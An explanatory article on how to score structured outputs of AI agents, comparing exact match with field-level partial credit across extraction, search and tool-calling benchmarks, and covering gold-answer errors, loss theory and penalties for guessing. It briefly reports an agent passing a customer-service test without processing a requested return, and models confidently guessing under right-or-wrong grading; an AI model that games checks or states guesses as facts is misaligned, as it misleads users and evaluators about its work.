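The ranking comes from a company with an interest in the result. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack and give email addresses at interfaze.ai, and their ranking includes Interfaze-Beta, a model built for structured extraction. Interfaze-Beta is sixth overall and doesn't lead on either score in the table. Singh and colleagues have published the data and the scoring code, so others can check the results.

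Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* adds newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best scores among its top entries, with 82.0% of values right and 54.2% of records perfect. Claude Opus 4.7 gets slightly more values right than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (78.7% against 77.9%) but fewer perfect records (42.4% against 44.2%). A developer who switched from Sonnet to Opus because of its higher Value Accuracy could have more records to correct.

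The gap also varies by source. On Wikipedia passages, the best Value Accuracy is 0.830 and the best Perfect Response is 0.526. On PDF pages, the best scores are 0.672 and 0.130, from different models. On meetings, Value Accuracy ranges from 0.088 to 0.237, but Perfect Response never exceeds 0.009 (about one record in 115), so exact match can't rank the models.

SO-Bench, the benchmark of records extracted from images, has similar reversals. With fuzzy comparison, Feng and colleagues found these results:

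| Model | Matching fields | Fully matching records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 11.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 62.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (2B) | 39.5% | 6.4% |

Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion parameters, matches fewer fields than the much larger Gemma 3 but completes twice as many records. Pooling may contribute to this, because large records dominate the first column but not the second, where a model that does well on small records and badly on large ones will look better.

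Some of the gap on SO-Bench comes from the scorer. Feng and colleagues inspected the errors and found that models often lost a full match because a field had the right meaning but different wording, which even the fuzzy comparison missed. The best model's true share of usable records is therefore probably higher than 18.9%, though they do not estimate by how much.

### Large schemas and long lists

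The often-cited low scores on *ExtractBench* need careful interpretation. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models 35 PDF documents each, and 107 of the 210 attempts produced a valid record.

All 42 attempts at the 369-field company filings failed, 20 because of trailing commas and 19 because the model returned nothing. Partial credit and exact match are both zero, so neither shows how many values the model had found. The 20 attempts with trailing commas might have scored well if the commas had been removed.

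For sports competitions, the models returned valid records in 27 of 30 attempts (90%) but passed only 12.5% of fields. The schema has 12 fields, and a whole list of athletes counts as one of them. Ferguson and colleagues explain that scoring whole lists lowers the pass rate even when most values inside them are right. The pass rate is nominally a partial-credit score, but on long lists it behaves much more like exact match.

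Credit agreements, with 13 short fields each, were much easier. Four models passed between 81% and 87% of fields, while the two Claude models scored zero because their provider rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. Ferguson and colleagues don't report how many agreements were fully right, and this can't be worked out from the field rate. GPT-5 failed 17 of 130 fields across ten agreements, so it could have got anywhere from none to eight of them fully right, depending on how the failures were distributed.

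Constrained decoding, a mode providers offer that blocks any token that would break the schema, does little to close the gap between field and record scores. In *ExtractBench*, it reduced the number of valid records from 107 to 77, partly because every provider rejected the résumé schema as too complex. On about 1,200 SO-Bench records with schemas that both OpenAI's and Google's modes support, it raised GPT-4o's share of valid records from 92.4% to 99.7% but lowered its share of matching fields from 63.0% to 60.5%. When Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the meetings, Value Accuracy changed by between −0.007 and +0.033. Most of the imperfect records on SOB and SO-Bench have the right format but wrong values, which constrained decoding can't detect.

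### Tables that agents fill from the web

The benchmarks above give the model its source document. *WideSearch* (2025) tests agents that have to find the information themselves, for example by collecting the same facts about many organisations. The agent returns a table, which works like a list of records with the columns as fields. The benchmark has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and three main scores:

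- Item-level F1 compares the cells of the two tables.
- Row-level F1 counts a row only if the whole row matches.
- Success Rate counts a table only if all of it matches.

The row-level score lies between partial credit and exact match because it applies exact match to each row and then gives credit for the share of rows that match. Text doesn't have to be identical to match. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which uses the official scoring code, describes using a language model to judge matches.

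*SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system whose agents share a search, reaches 80.3 on items and 56.5 on rows, both out of 100. A simpler agent that alternates between reasoning and searching gets 72.9 and 50.9. Most of the improvement comes from finding more of the required information. Item recall rises from 70.2 to 79.7, and precision by only one point.

Two other systems in the same comparison rank differently on the two scores. A-MapReduce scores higher than Web2BigTable on items (76.0 to 73.8) but lower on rows (51.4 to 54.5). A user would choose Web2BigTable to get complete entries about each organisation, or A-MapReduce to get as many separate facts as possible.

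*FALCA* (2026), a more recent paper on training search agents, reports only item-level F1 on the English tasks. Readers can infer little from this score about how many rows a user could rely on without checking them, and even less about whole tables.

The most informative recent results for whole tables come from *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark with 228 tables. The strongest system tested, GPT-5.5, scores 92.8 on items and 53.7 on rows, and gets 19.3% of tables entirely right. The item score measures only whether the agent found the right entries, such as the right list of election districts, so it is not comparable with the item score in *WideSearch*. A separate score covers the cells, and Claude Opus 4.7 leads on it with 75.6.

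GPT-5.5's errors must cluster strongly in these tables, with some tables almost free of errors and others containing many. If each row had an independent 53.7% chance of being right, a table of three rows would be fully right only 15% of the time, and one election table in the benchmark has 34 rows.

Counting repeated attempts can raise whole-table scores. *WideSearch* reports both the average Success Rate over several runs and Pass@N, which counts a task as solved if any of N runs succeeds. An agent with a 5% chance of success per run would score about 19% on Pass@4 if its runs were independent. A comparison with the average item score should therefore use the average Success Rate rather than Pass@N.

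The full-completion and partial scores of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, should not be compared with each other in this way.

The newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, appear to have no published results on any of the benchmarks in this section. They may well do better than the models above, but it is unknown how much closer their exact-match and partial-credit scores are.

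### Why steady progress can look sudden

If successive versions of a model get 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of fields right, their exact-match scores on 20-field records with independent errors are 1%, 4%, 12% and 36%. Someone who follows only exact match would see two versions that hardly work, then a modest improvement, then a large one, and would miss that field accuracy rose by five percentage points each time.

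Search agents show the same pattern. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) tested three models in three set-ups on *WideSearch*, giving nine pairs of item and row scores. The weakest combination of model and set-up scored 20.8 on items and 1.5 on rows. Another scored 11 points higher on items (32.2) but only 5 points higher on rows (6.3). Among stronger combinations, a gain of 13 points on items (from 52.8 to 65.6) came with a gain of 18 points on rows (from 15.9 to 33.8). The pattern is not perfectly regular, since the combination with the best item score was slightly behind another on rows.

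This effect was at the centre of a dispute about emergent abilities, skills that small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. On arithmetic problems, larger models in the GPT-3 family improved abruptly when the whole answer had to be right, but smoothly when the score counted the wrong digits. They also showed that small test sets exaggerate the jumps. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a hundred problems and so appear to lack the skill completely.

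Jason Wei, who helped popularise the term "emergent abilities", replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them even though it is close. On this view, the jump is real for the user even if the underlying ability improves gradually.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, 2024) reports that on some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the model's training loss (its error in predicting text) fell below a certain level, even with smooth scores. So although exact match can create an apparent jump, not every jump comes from exact match. For structured answers, a simple check is to plot field accuracy and exact match over the same versions of a model. If field accuracy rises steadily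 while exact match jumps, the jump probably comes from the scoring.

When field accuracy is near 100%, a small increase in it can accompany a large increase in the share of perfect records. If each record has 100 fields and errors are independent, raising field accuracy from 99% to 99.5% raises the share of perfect records from 37% to 61%.

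## When should an evaluation require every field to be right?

An evaluation should require every field to be right when one wrong field spoils the record for whoever uses it. That depends mainly on what happens after the agent returns its answer, such as whether a program acts on the record immediately or a person reads and corrects it first.

### Outputs that run unattended

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing the cheapest suitable model for each tool call, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy 150 shares at the current price. The agent has to fill in the order type, symbol, price and amount. Writing "Sell" instead of "Buy" makes the opposite trade, and writing 1500 instead of 150 commits ten times as much money, yet either error alone still gives a field accuracy of 0.75.

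When a program acts on every output without a check, the exact-match rate estimates how often the program acts correctly. A company that automatically processes 1,000 invoices with an exact-match rate of 90% should expect to process about 100 of them incorrectly. Field accuracy can't provide this estimate because it doesn't show how the errors are spread across the invoices.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used test of tool calls that scores calls all-or-nothing. The test parses calls into abstract syntax trees, which separate the function from its arguments, and compares the trees. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, restates the rule as instructions for a judge model. The function name must match exactly, and a missing or extra argument fails the call. Parallel calls may come in any order, but their number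 must be correct.

Requiring every field to match can reject calls that would have worked. According to Agarwal and colleagues, BFCL's checker requires every argument in the gold call, even one that the tool would fill in by default, and it compares lists in order even when the order doesn't matter. Their more lenient checker raised GPT-5.3-chat's measured accuracy from 84.1% to 86.7% on 2,351 of BFCL's single-turn tasks, and from 0% to 53% on ConFETTI, a set of tool-calling conversations that BFCL's checker wasn't designed for. Exact match therefore estimates the success rate only if the scorer accepts every answer that would have the same effect as the gold answer.

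It also matters whether a wrong call takes effect. A misspelled argument name usually produces an error message and a chance to try again, whereas a mistaken sell order goes through. BFCL runs the calls for its multi-turn tasks in a simulated environment and compares the final state with the expected one. Agarwal and colleagues found that 12% to 45% of correct turns, depending on the model, included at least one failed call, so requiring every call to be right would have marked many correct turns as failures.

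But checking the final state can be too lenient. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service task from τ²-Bench in which a user wants to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. It still passed because the expected final state was an unchanged database and no rule required the return.

### Records that a person corrects

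Suppose a clerk checks every 20-field record before anyone uses it, taking 100 seconds to check each record and another 30 seconds to fix each mistake. Agent A makes one mistake in every record. Agent B gets 60 of 100 records entirely right and makes five mistakes in each of the other 40.

| For 100 records | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Field accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Exact match | 0% | 60% |
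| Mistakes to fix | 100 | 200 |
| Time spent fixing them | 50 minutes | 100 minutes |

Checking takes 167 minutes for either agent, so the clerk finishes sooner with Agent A. A company that processed the records without human review would choose Agent B, because Agent A makes at least one mistake in every record.

Field accuracy only approximates the clerk's work. Changing a currency code takes a few seconds, while finding a missing order number in a long contract may take minutes. An evaluator could allow for this by weighting each field by the time it takes to correct. Correction time also stops rising once a record has so many mistakes that retyping it is quicker.

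Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. Its example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. Anthropic considers this agent meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. The difference matters to a human colleague who takes over the case and has only the refund left to do, and to a developer who wants to know whether the agent is improving, but it would matter little to a customer who never gets the refund.

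### Fields that must always be right

In many records, some fields matter much more than others. The accounts department in the invoice example needs the supplier, currency and total to be right before it can pay. It would also like the date and the four values in the invoice lines to be right, but a mistake there is only a nuisance. A scoring rule can require the critical fields and grade the rest:

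score = C × (0.5 + 0.5 × G)

C is 1 if every critical field is right and 0 otherwise, and G is the share of the other fields that are right.

| Invoice returned | Field accuracy | Exact match | Critical fields required |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight leaves right | 1.000 | 1 | 1.0 |
| One quantity wrong | 0.875 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Date and both quantities wrong | 0.625 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total wrong | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

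Field accuracy ranks the invoice with the wrong total above the one with three minor mistakes, but the department can pay only the second. The 0.5 inside the brackets is a choice, but without it, an invoice with every critical field right and every other field wrong would score 0, the same as one that nobody can pay.

It is best to report C and G separately as well, because an average score of 0.72 could mean that 72% of invoices are perfect and the rest unpayable, or that 80% are payable and those score 0.9 on average.

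Evaluators should choose the critical fields before they see any results, because the choice strongly affects the score. If an agent gets each field right 95% of the time, independently, it gets three critical fields right on 86% of invoices and all eight fields right on 66%. Evaluators can test whether a field is critical by asking whether a wrong value would change what the program or the reader does next.

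Tool-Veritas, a benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, uses a similar rule. Each required outcome, such as a created file or an updated database record, gets a check worth 0 or 1, and the scorer multiplies the results, so one failure makes the product 0. A judge model then assesses qualities such as the clarity of the agent's reply but cannot override a failed check. In tests of six models on 70 tasks, the benchmark's verdicts matched those of human experts in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). In the other 19, it failed a run that the experts accepted.

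This agreement is higher than the 69% to 90% the same team found when it audited four existing benchmarks. But the team designed Tool-Veritas and has an interest in its success, and the tasks and most of the models were different. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the rule itself is better.

### Errors in the gold answers

If each gold field is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a perfect agent can expect to match a whole record of n fields with probability

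highest exact-match rate = (1 − e)ⁿ

This assumes that the agent never happens to give the same wrong value as the gold answer.

| Fields per record | 1% of gold fields wrong | 3% of gold fields wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 78% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

Gold errors lower field accuracy far less than exact match, since a perfect agent would still get 99% or 97% of fields right. They also add to the agent's own errors. An agent that gets 99% of fields right returns 82% of 20-field records without a mistake, but it would score only about 67% on exact match if 1% of gold fields were wrong.

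Wrong gold values, like an agent's mistakes, affect exact-match scores less when they cluster in the same records. If 1% of gold values are wrong and each record has 20 fields, there is one wrong value for every five records. An agent that gets every field right can then score at most 80% if the wrong values are all in different records, and 99% if they fill whole records. If the errors are independent, the limit is about 82%, which is close to the worst case.

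Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a case where one wrong expected value failed a correct answer. A user asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of the remaining ones. The agent made all five expected tool calls, left the database in the right state and correctly answered $708. It failed because the scorer checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Averaging the seven checks would have given the agent 6/7.

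Across the four benchmarks in the audit, the official verdict differed from that of human experts on 92 of 496 tasks (18.5%), including 40 of 200 from BFCL. Gold errors caused only some of these disagreements. Others came from overly strict comparison or from judge models, and some official verdicts were too lenient. The audit tested only one agent on each benchmark, so the rates could differ for other agents.

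Error rates in the gold answers of other datasets vary widely. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 27% of the entries in ConFETTI, using GPT-5 to flag suspected errors and a person to decide on each. If all of those entries would have caused a correct call to be marked wrong, no agent could have scored above 73% before the corrections. In the Structured Output Benchmark, by contrast, an estimated 3% of text records contain an error, so the ceiling is about 97%. The best model got only 53% of the text records right, so gold errors explain little of its shortfall.

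Strict comparison, like faulty gold answers, can lower scores. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Anthropic reports that the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after the team corrected these problems and gave the model a less restrictive agent set-up, so the grader does not explain the whole increase.

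Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and testing the grader on an answer known to be correct. For structured answers, a second annotator could independently fill in a sample of the records. If the two annotators agree on every field in only 80% of records, the difference between agents scoring 85% and 90% may reflect the annotators' habits more than the agents' performance.

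### When every system scores near zero

On a hard dataset, exact match can fail to distinguish a poor system from a much better one. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 50% of fields right and one that gets 70% right would both probably score zero on 200 records of 20 fields. The better agent would have only about a 15% chance of getting at least one of the 200 records entirely right. This problem occurred with the meeting transcripts in the Structured Output Benchmark.

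A company can still conclude from a score of zero that it cannot leave the agent unattended. With no successes in 200 records, the true success rate is probably below 1.5%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. But a developer can't tell from a zero which version to keep. The agent may not be at fault, either. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task every time over many trials, the usual cause is a broken task or grader.

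Exact match also doesn't show which field failed, but the scorer has to compare the individual values anyway and can easily save the results. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) reports two scores for each set of tool calls. The first requires the right functions and argument names, and the second also requires identical argument values. An agent that does well on the first and badly on the second picks the right tools but fills in the wrong values.

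### How precisely 200 records measure each score

Partial credit usually gives a more precise estimate from the same number of records. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of records. A binary score with an average near 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a graded score has a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard errors for 200 records are

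exact match: 0.5 / √200 = 0.035

partial credit: 0.25 / √200 = 0.018

A 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 percentage points either side of the exact-match score and 3.5 either side of the graded score. The evaluator would need 800 records to measure exact match as precisely as the graded score.

Partial-credit scores usually have less sampling error than exact-match scores, but this helps less when comparing two systems, because the systems' partial-credit scores are usually closer together too. Suppose one agent gets 95% of fields right and another 97%, with independent errors on 20-field records. Their exact-match rates are 36% and 54%. If each agent processes a separate set of 200 records, the difference in field accuracy is about 4.6 times its standard error and the difference in exact match about 3.8 times, so either score would clearly separate the two agents.

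A company that needs to know how many invoices it can pay without human review is better off with a rough estimate of exact match than a precise estimate of field accuracy. Field accuracy doesn't give the share of invoices that are entirely right, however many records go into the estimate.

Evaluators can compare two agents' exact-match scores more precisely, without collecting more records, by testing both agents on the same ones. If each agent got about half right on its own set of 200 records, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 5 percentage points. When both agents are tested on the same 200 records, only records that one agent gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If one agent alone is right on 20 records and the other alone is right on 10, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7.

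Repeated runs are useful too, especially when a language model does the scoring. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, and its success rate ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of the variation came from the agent and part from the judge model, which wrote new criteria for each run. A single run would be a poor basis for choosing between two agents whose success rates differ by a few points.

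### What a high average can hide

Easy fields can inflate a partial-credit score. Suppose that 12 of the 20 fields in a record are nearly always the same, such as the country, the currency and the type of document. An agent that always gets those right and gets each of the other eight right half the time has a field accuracy of 80%. If its errors are independent, it gets every field right in only 0.4% of records.

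One remedy is to compare the agent with a baseline that fills in the most common value for every field. In this example, the baseline scores 60% and the agent scores 80%, so the agent achieves half of the possible 40-point improvement. Another remedy is to report accuracy for each field, which separates the 12 easy fields from the 8 hard ones. Neither remedy measures the share of records that are usable.

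Scores for the steps of a task have the same weakness. Strands Agents' *Partial Completion Evaluator*, part of a toolkit for testing agents, uses a judge model to estimate what fraction of the user's goal an agent achieved. In its documentation, an agent that finds a flight but fails to book it scores 0.4, and one that books the flight but cannot send a confirmation scores 0.8. The default pass mark is 0.5, so the first agent fails and the second passes, as they should. But if the task had more steps before the booking, an agent could plausibly pass without booking anything. The documentation recommends using the score alongside a binary score for the whole goal.

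How much an average can obscure also depends on the purpose of the test. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which start with low pass rates, from regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it could do before and should have a pass rate near 100%. Partial credit is more useful in capability tests, where most records still contain mistakes. In a regression test on 500 eight-field invoices, a new fault that makes the total wrong on 20 of them would lower field accuracy by only half a percentage point. Exact match would fall by four points if those invoices were previously perfect.

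### Sending doubtful records to a person

Many companies can estimate how trustworthy each record is and send only the doubtful ones to a person. CONSTRUCT, the method that Goh and Mueller present in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, makes this estimate without a gold answer. It calls a language model five times with different instructions. In some calls the model estimates how likely the whole record is to be correct, in some it scores each field, and in some it first lists suspicious fields. CONSTRUCT averages the results into one score for the record and one for each field.

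In one example, an invoice for $1,530.00 is dated 12 February 2024, but the model returns a total of 1530.50 and the impossible date 2024-02-31. CONSTRUCT scores the supplier 0.99, the currency 0.98, the total 0.16 and the date 0.03, so a reviewer knows to check the total and the date. A scorer that accepted amounts within 0.1% of the correct value, as *ExtractBench* does, would have passed the total.

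CONSTRUCT combines field scores into a record score using the harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. For the four scores above, the harmonic mean is 0.10, compared with an ordinary average of 0.54. This follows the logic of exact match, where one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. CONSTRUCT then combines this kind of estimate with the direct judgements of the whole record, which gives the invoice a score of 0.18.

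Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices, 200 of which contain a mistake, and sends the 250 with the lowest scores to a clerk. If 160 of the faulty invoices are among those 250, the other 40 are among the 750 that go through unchecked, an error rate of 5.3%. Picking the 250 at random would have left the rate at about 20%. The company should measure exact match on the 750 invoices that nobody checks and field accuracy on the 250 that the clerk corrects.

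Goh and Mueller, whose company sells this kind of checking, write that such scores let teams review 1–5% of cases by hand and automate the rest reliably. But in their own benchmark, no model got more than 77% of the records right on any of the four datasets, so even a perfect error detector would have to flag at least 23% for human review. The claim could still hold for simpler documents, where models make far fewer mistakes.

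Goh and Mueller designed the trust scores to separate wrong records from right ones, not to act as probabilities, so a score of 0.18 doesn't mean that a record has an 18% chance of being right. A company therefore has to choose the cut-off for sending records to a clerk by testing it on records with known answers, weighing the cost of a review against the cost of a mistake. If a review costs 2 euros and a wrong payment costs 100, it is worth reviewing any record with more than a 2% chance of being wrong, assuming that the clerk catches every mistake.

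## Does the scoring rule change which answer is best to give?

An agent that knows the correct value of every field should return the same record under either rule, because that record gets the maximum score of 1 on both exact match and field accuracy. The best answer can depend on the rule only when the agent is unsure of at least one value.

### A record that cannot be right

Suppose a stain covers part of an invoice and the agent has to return the supplier and the currency. From what it can read, it gives a 40% chance to Acme UK billing in pounds (GBP), 30% to Acme Europe billing in euros (EUR) and 30% to Acme Europe billing in Swiss francs (CHF). The most probable value for the supplier field alone is Acme Europe, at 60%, and the most probable value for the currency field alone is GBP, at 40%.

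| Answer | Expected field accuracy | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Acme Europe, GBP | 0.50 | 0% |
| Acme Europe, EUR | 0.45 | 30% |
| Acme Europe, CHF | 0.45 | 30% |
| Acme UK, GBP | 0.40 | 40% |

The answer with the best expected field accuracy is a record that the agent believes to be impossible. It works as a hedge because exactly one of its two fields is right whichever of the three records is true, so it always scores 0.5. Acme UK with GBP has both fields right 40% of the time and both wrong the other 60%, so its expected score is 0.4.

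The hedge always contains one mistake, while the answer "Acme UK with GBP" contains 1.2 on average. The hedge is therefore better for a clerk who corrects every record, but not for a program that pays invoices unchecked.

Language models normally write a record from left to right, with each value depending on the text before it, instead of comparing whole records like this. If a model's probabilities matched these beliefs and it always wrote the most probable next value, it would start with Acme Europe and continue with EUR or CHF, because GBP has zero probability once the supplier is Acme Europe. Neither of those records is the best answer under either rule. If the schema put the currency first, the same model would write GBP and then Acme UK, which is the best answer under exact match.

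### The general result

The theory comes from multi-label classification, where a program decides which labels from a fixed list apply to an item, such as the topics of a news article. Researchers there usually measure losses, so lower is better. The Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong, and the subset 0/1 loss is 1 if any label is wrong and 0 otherwise. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) notes that the opposite of Hamming loss is the Hamming score, which corresponds to field accuracy, and the opposite of subset 0/1 loss is exact match.

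Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, in *Regret Analysis for Performance Metrics in Multi-Label Classification* (2010), give the best prediction under each loss. In the terms used for structured answers:

best for field accuracy: in each field, the value with the highest probability given the document

best for exact match: the whole record with the highest probability given the document

Expected field accuracy is the average of each field's chance of being right. Changing one field affects only that field's chance, so the agent can choose each value separately. The expected exact-match score is the probability that the whole record is correct. Dembczyński and colleagues work with yes/no labels, but the same reasoning applies to fields with many possible values.

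Weighting the fields doesn't change which answer is best. If the total counts four times as much as the date, the best total to give is still the most probable one. A gate that requires several critical fields to be right does change the best answer, because the agent then has to choose the values for those fields together.

Finding the best answer can also take different information under the two rules. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that each label's separate probability is enough for any loss that splits up by label, while the subset 0/1 loss (exact match) can require the probability of every combination of labels. With 20 yes/no labels, that means 20 probabilities for a loss that splits up by label and more than a million for every combination.

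### When the two best answers coincide

Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the same answer is best under both rules if either of two conditions holds:

- The fields are independent of each other, given the document.
- One record has a probability of at least 50%.

If the fields are independent, the probability of a record is the product of its fields' probabilities, so the most probable value for each field together make the most probable record. If a record has a probability of at least 50%, so does each of its values, and no other value for the same field can be more probable.

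The stained invoice meets neither condition. If the chance of Acme UK with GBP rose to 52%, with 24% for each of the others, that record would be best under both rules. The same record is also best under both rules whenever the agent is choosing between only two, because one of them must have a probability of at least 50%.

Fields are independent here if the agent's remaining uncertainty about one, after reading the document, is unrelated to its uncertainty about the others. Supplier and currency are closely related across a company's invoices, but if one invoice shows both clearly and only a digit of the date and a digit of one quantity are illegible, the agent can guess each digit separately. Exact-match and partial-credit scoring are more likely to favor different answers when several fields depend on the same unresolved question, such as which of three companies named on the page is the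 supplier.

### What the wrong choice can cost

The two losses limit each other only loosely. The share of wrong fields is at most the share of wrong records, and at least that share divided by the number of fields per record. If 20% of eight-field records contain a mistake, between 2.5% and 20% of all fields are wrong.

Dembczyński and colleagues measure the loss from optimizing for the wrong score as regret, which is how far an answer's expected score falls short of the best possible under the same rule. They show that the best answer for field accuracy can lose almost 50 percentage points on exact match. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 49% to Acme UK with GBP, 49% to Acme Europe with EUR and 2% to Acme UK with EUR. Acme UK and EUR each have a 51% chance of being correct, so the best answer for field accuracy combines them. Compared with either of the 49% answers, this combination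 raises expected field accuracy from 0.50 to 0.51 but lowers the chance of an exact match from 49% to 2%.

The loss in the other direction can be larger. For m yes/no labels, where m is more than 3, the best answer for exact match can fall short on the Hamming loss by almost

(m − 2) / (m + 2)

On a form with eight yes/no questions, choosing the most probable set of answers can lower expected field accuracy by almost 0.6, the limit for eight labels. This happens when the agent assigns a probability slightly above 10% to one set and slightly below 10% to each of nine others, which are the exact opposite set and the eight sets that differ from the opposite in one answer. The first set is the most probable, but its expected field accuracy is only about 0.2. The opposite set has an expected field accuracy of about 0.8 and almost the same chance of being entirely right.

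These worst cases assume a classifier that can represent any distribution of labels. Results in practice are milder. *Multi-label classification* (2020), a paper on whether the two measures really conflict, reports that when there are few labels, algorithms that optimise Hamming loss often match or beat those that optimise exact match directly, even when scored on exact match. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* notes that dozens of published results show gains under Hamming loss from modelling labels together, although in theory each label can be handled alone.

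Neither finding contradicts the theorem, which assumes the probabilities are known when choosing an answer. A classifier has to learn them from limited data, so training it on the target that is easier to learn from may improve both scores.

An evaluator who wants partial credit without rewarding impossible records can score related fields together. Suppose supplier, currency and the pair of them count as three units, and the pair is right only if both fields are. SO-Bench similarly counts containers as well as leaves. The hedge of Acme Europe with GBP now scores 0.33 on average, while each of the three records the agent believes possible scores 0.40. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) proposes a family of losses to overcome the disadvantages of the Hamming and subset 0/1 losses.

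### Guessing and blank fields

An agent can also leave a field blank. If the document contains a value that the agent can't read, and the scorer gives 0 for both a blank and a wrong value, guessing can't lower the expected score under either exact-match or partial-credit scoring.

Partial credit doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If an agent filling in the same eight-leaf invoice is certain of seven leaves but only 10% sure of the total, leaving the total blank gives a field accuracy of 0.875 and an exact match of 0. Guessing raises the expected field accuracy to 0.8875 and the expected exact match to 0.10. The incentive is eight times as strong under exact match because a correct guess would make the whole record correct. But if another field were already certain to be wrong, guessing would add nothing to the exact-match score, while still adding 0.0125 to expected field accuracy.

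Null can be the best answer when the gold answer may itself be null. If the agent is 60% sure that an invoice has no purchase order number, it should return null, because that is the most probable value. But null can mean either "the document has no such value" or "I couldn't read it", and a scorer can't distinguish the two. A separate marker for unreadable values would solve this.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the incentive to guess helps explain why language models keep confidently stating falsehoods. They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. They show formally that if a grader gives only 1 or 0, and always gives "I don't know" a 0, abstaining is never the model's best response, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

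The argument also depends on how common such graders are. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a graded scale that might still rank an honest "I don't know" below a flawed answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, adds that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. They influence which models and training methods developers keep.

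*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, includes an example from SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer mistakes, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

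### Putting a price on wrong answers

A scorer can discourage guessing by giving 1 for a correct value, 0 for a blank and −λ for a wrong value. If the agent's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for a blank, only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty λ | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
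| 9 | 90% |

An evaluator who starts from a threshold t can calculate the penalty as t/(1 − t). For the 75% threshold, the formula gives 3. The 2025 preprint gives 2, but the 2026 version gives 3.

Other papers use different numbers for the same rule, but all the versions favour the same decisions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t, 0 and −t for the same outcomes. With a threshold t of 75%, the first scale gives abstaining three-quarters of the score for a correct answer, and the second deducts three times as much for an error as it gives for a correct answer.

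On the stained invoice, a penalty of 1 per wrong field changes the best answer. The agent should return Acme Europe, which is 60% likely, and leave the currency blank, because GBP is only 40% likely. This answer no longer contains anything the agent believes to be impossible. With a penalty of 3, the agent should leave both fields blank.

Under exact match, the confidence threshold applies to the whole record. The agent can either decline and earn 0, or return a complete record and earn 1 if every field is correct and −λ otherwise. If it is 95% sure of each of eight independent fields, it is about 66% sure of the record. With a penalty of λ = 3, the threshold is 75%, so the agent should decline even though its confidence in each field is above the threshold.

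The penalty for a mistake should reflect the harm it does. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* advises penalizing invented values more than missing ones if inventing a value is worse for the user, and tolerating blanks if "I don't know" is a safe answer. In the earlier example, where a review costs 2 euros and a wrong payment costs 100, the 98% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 49.

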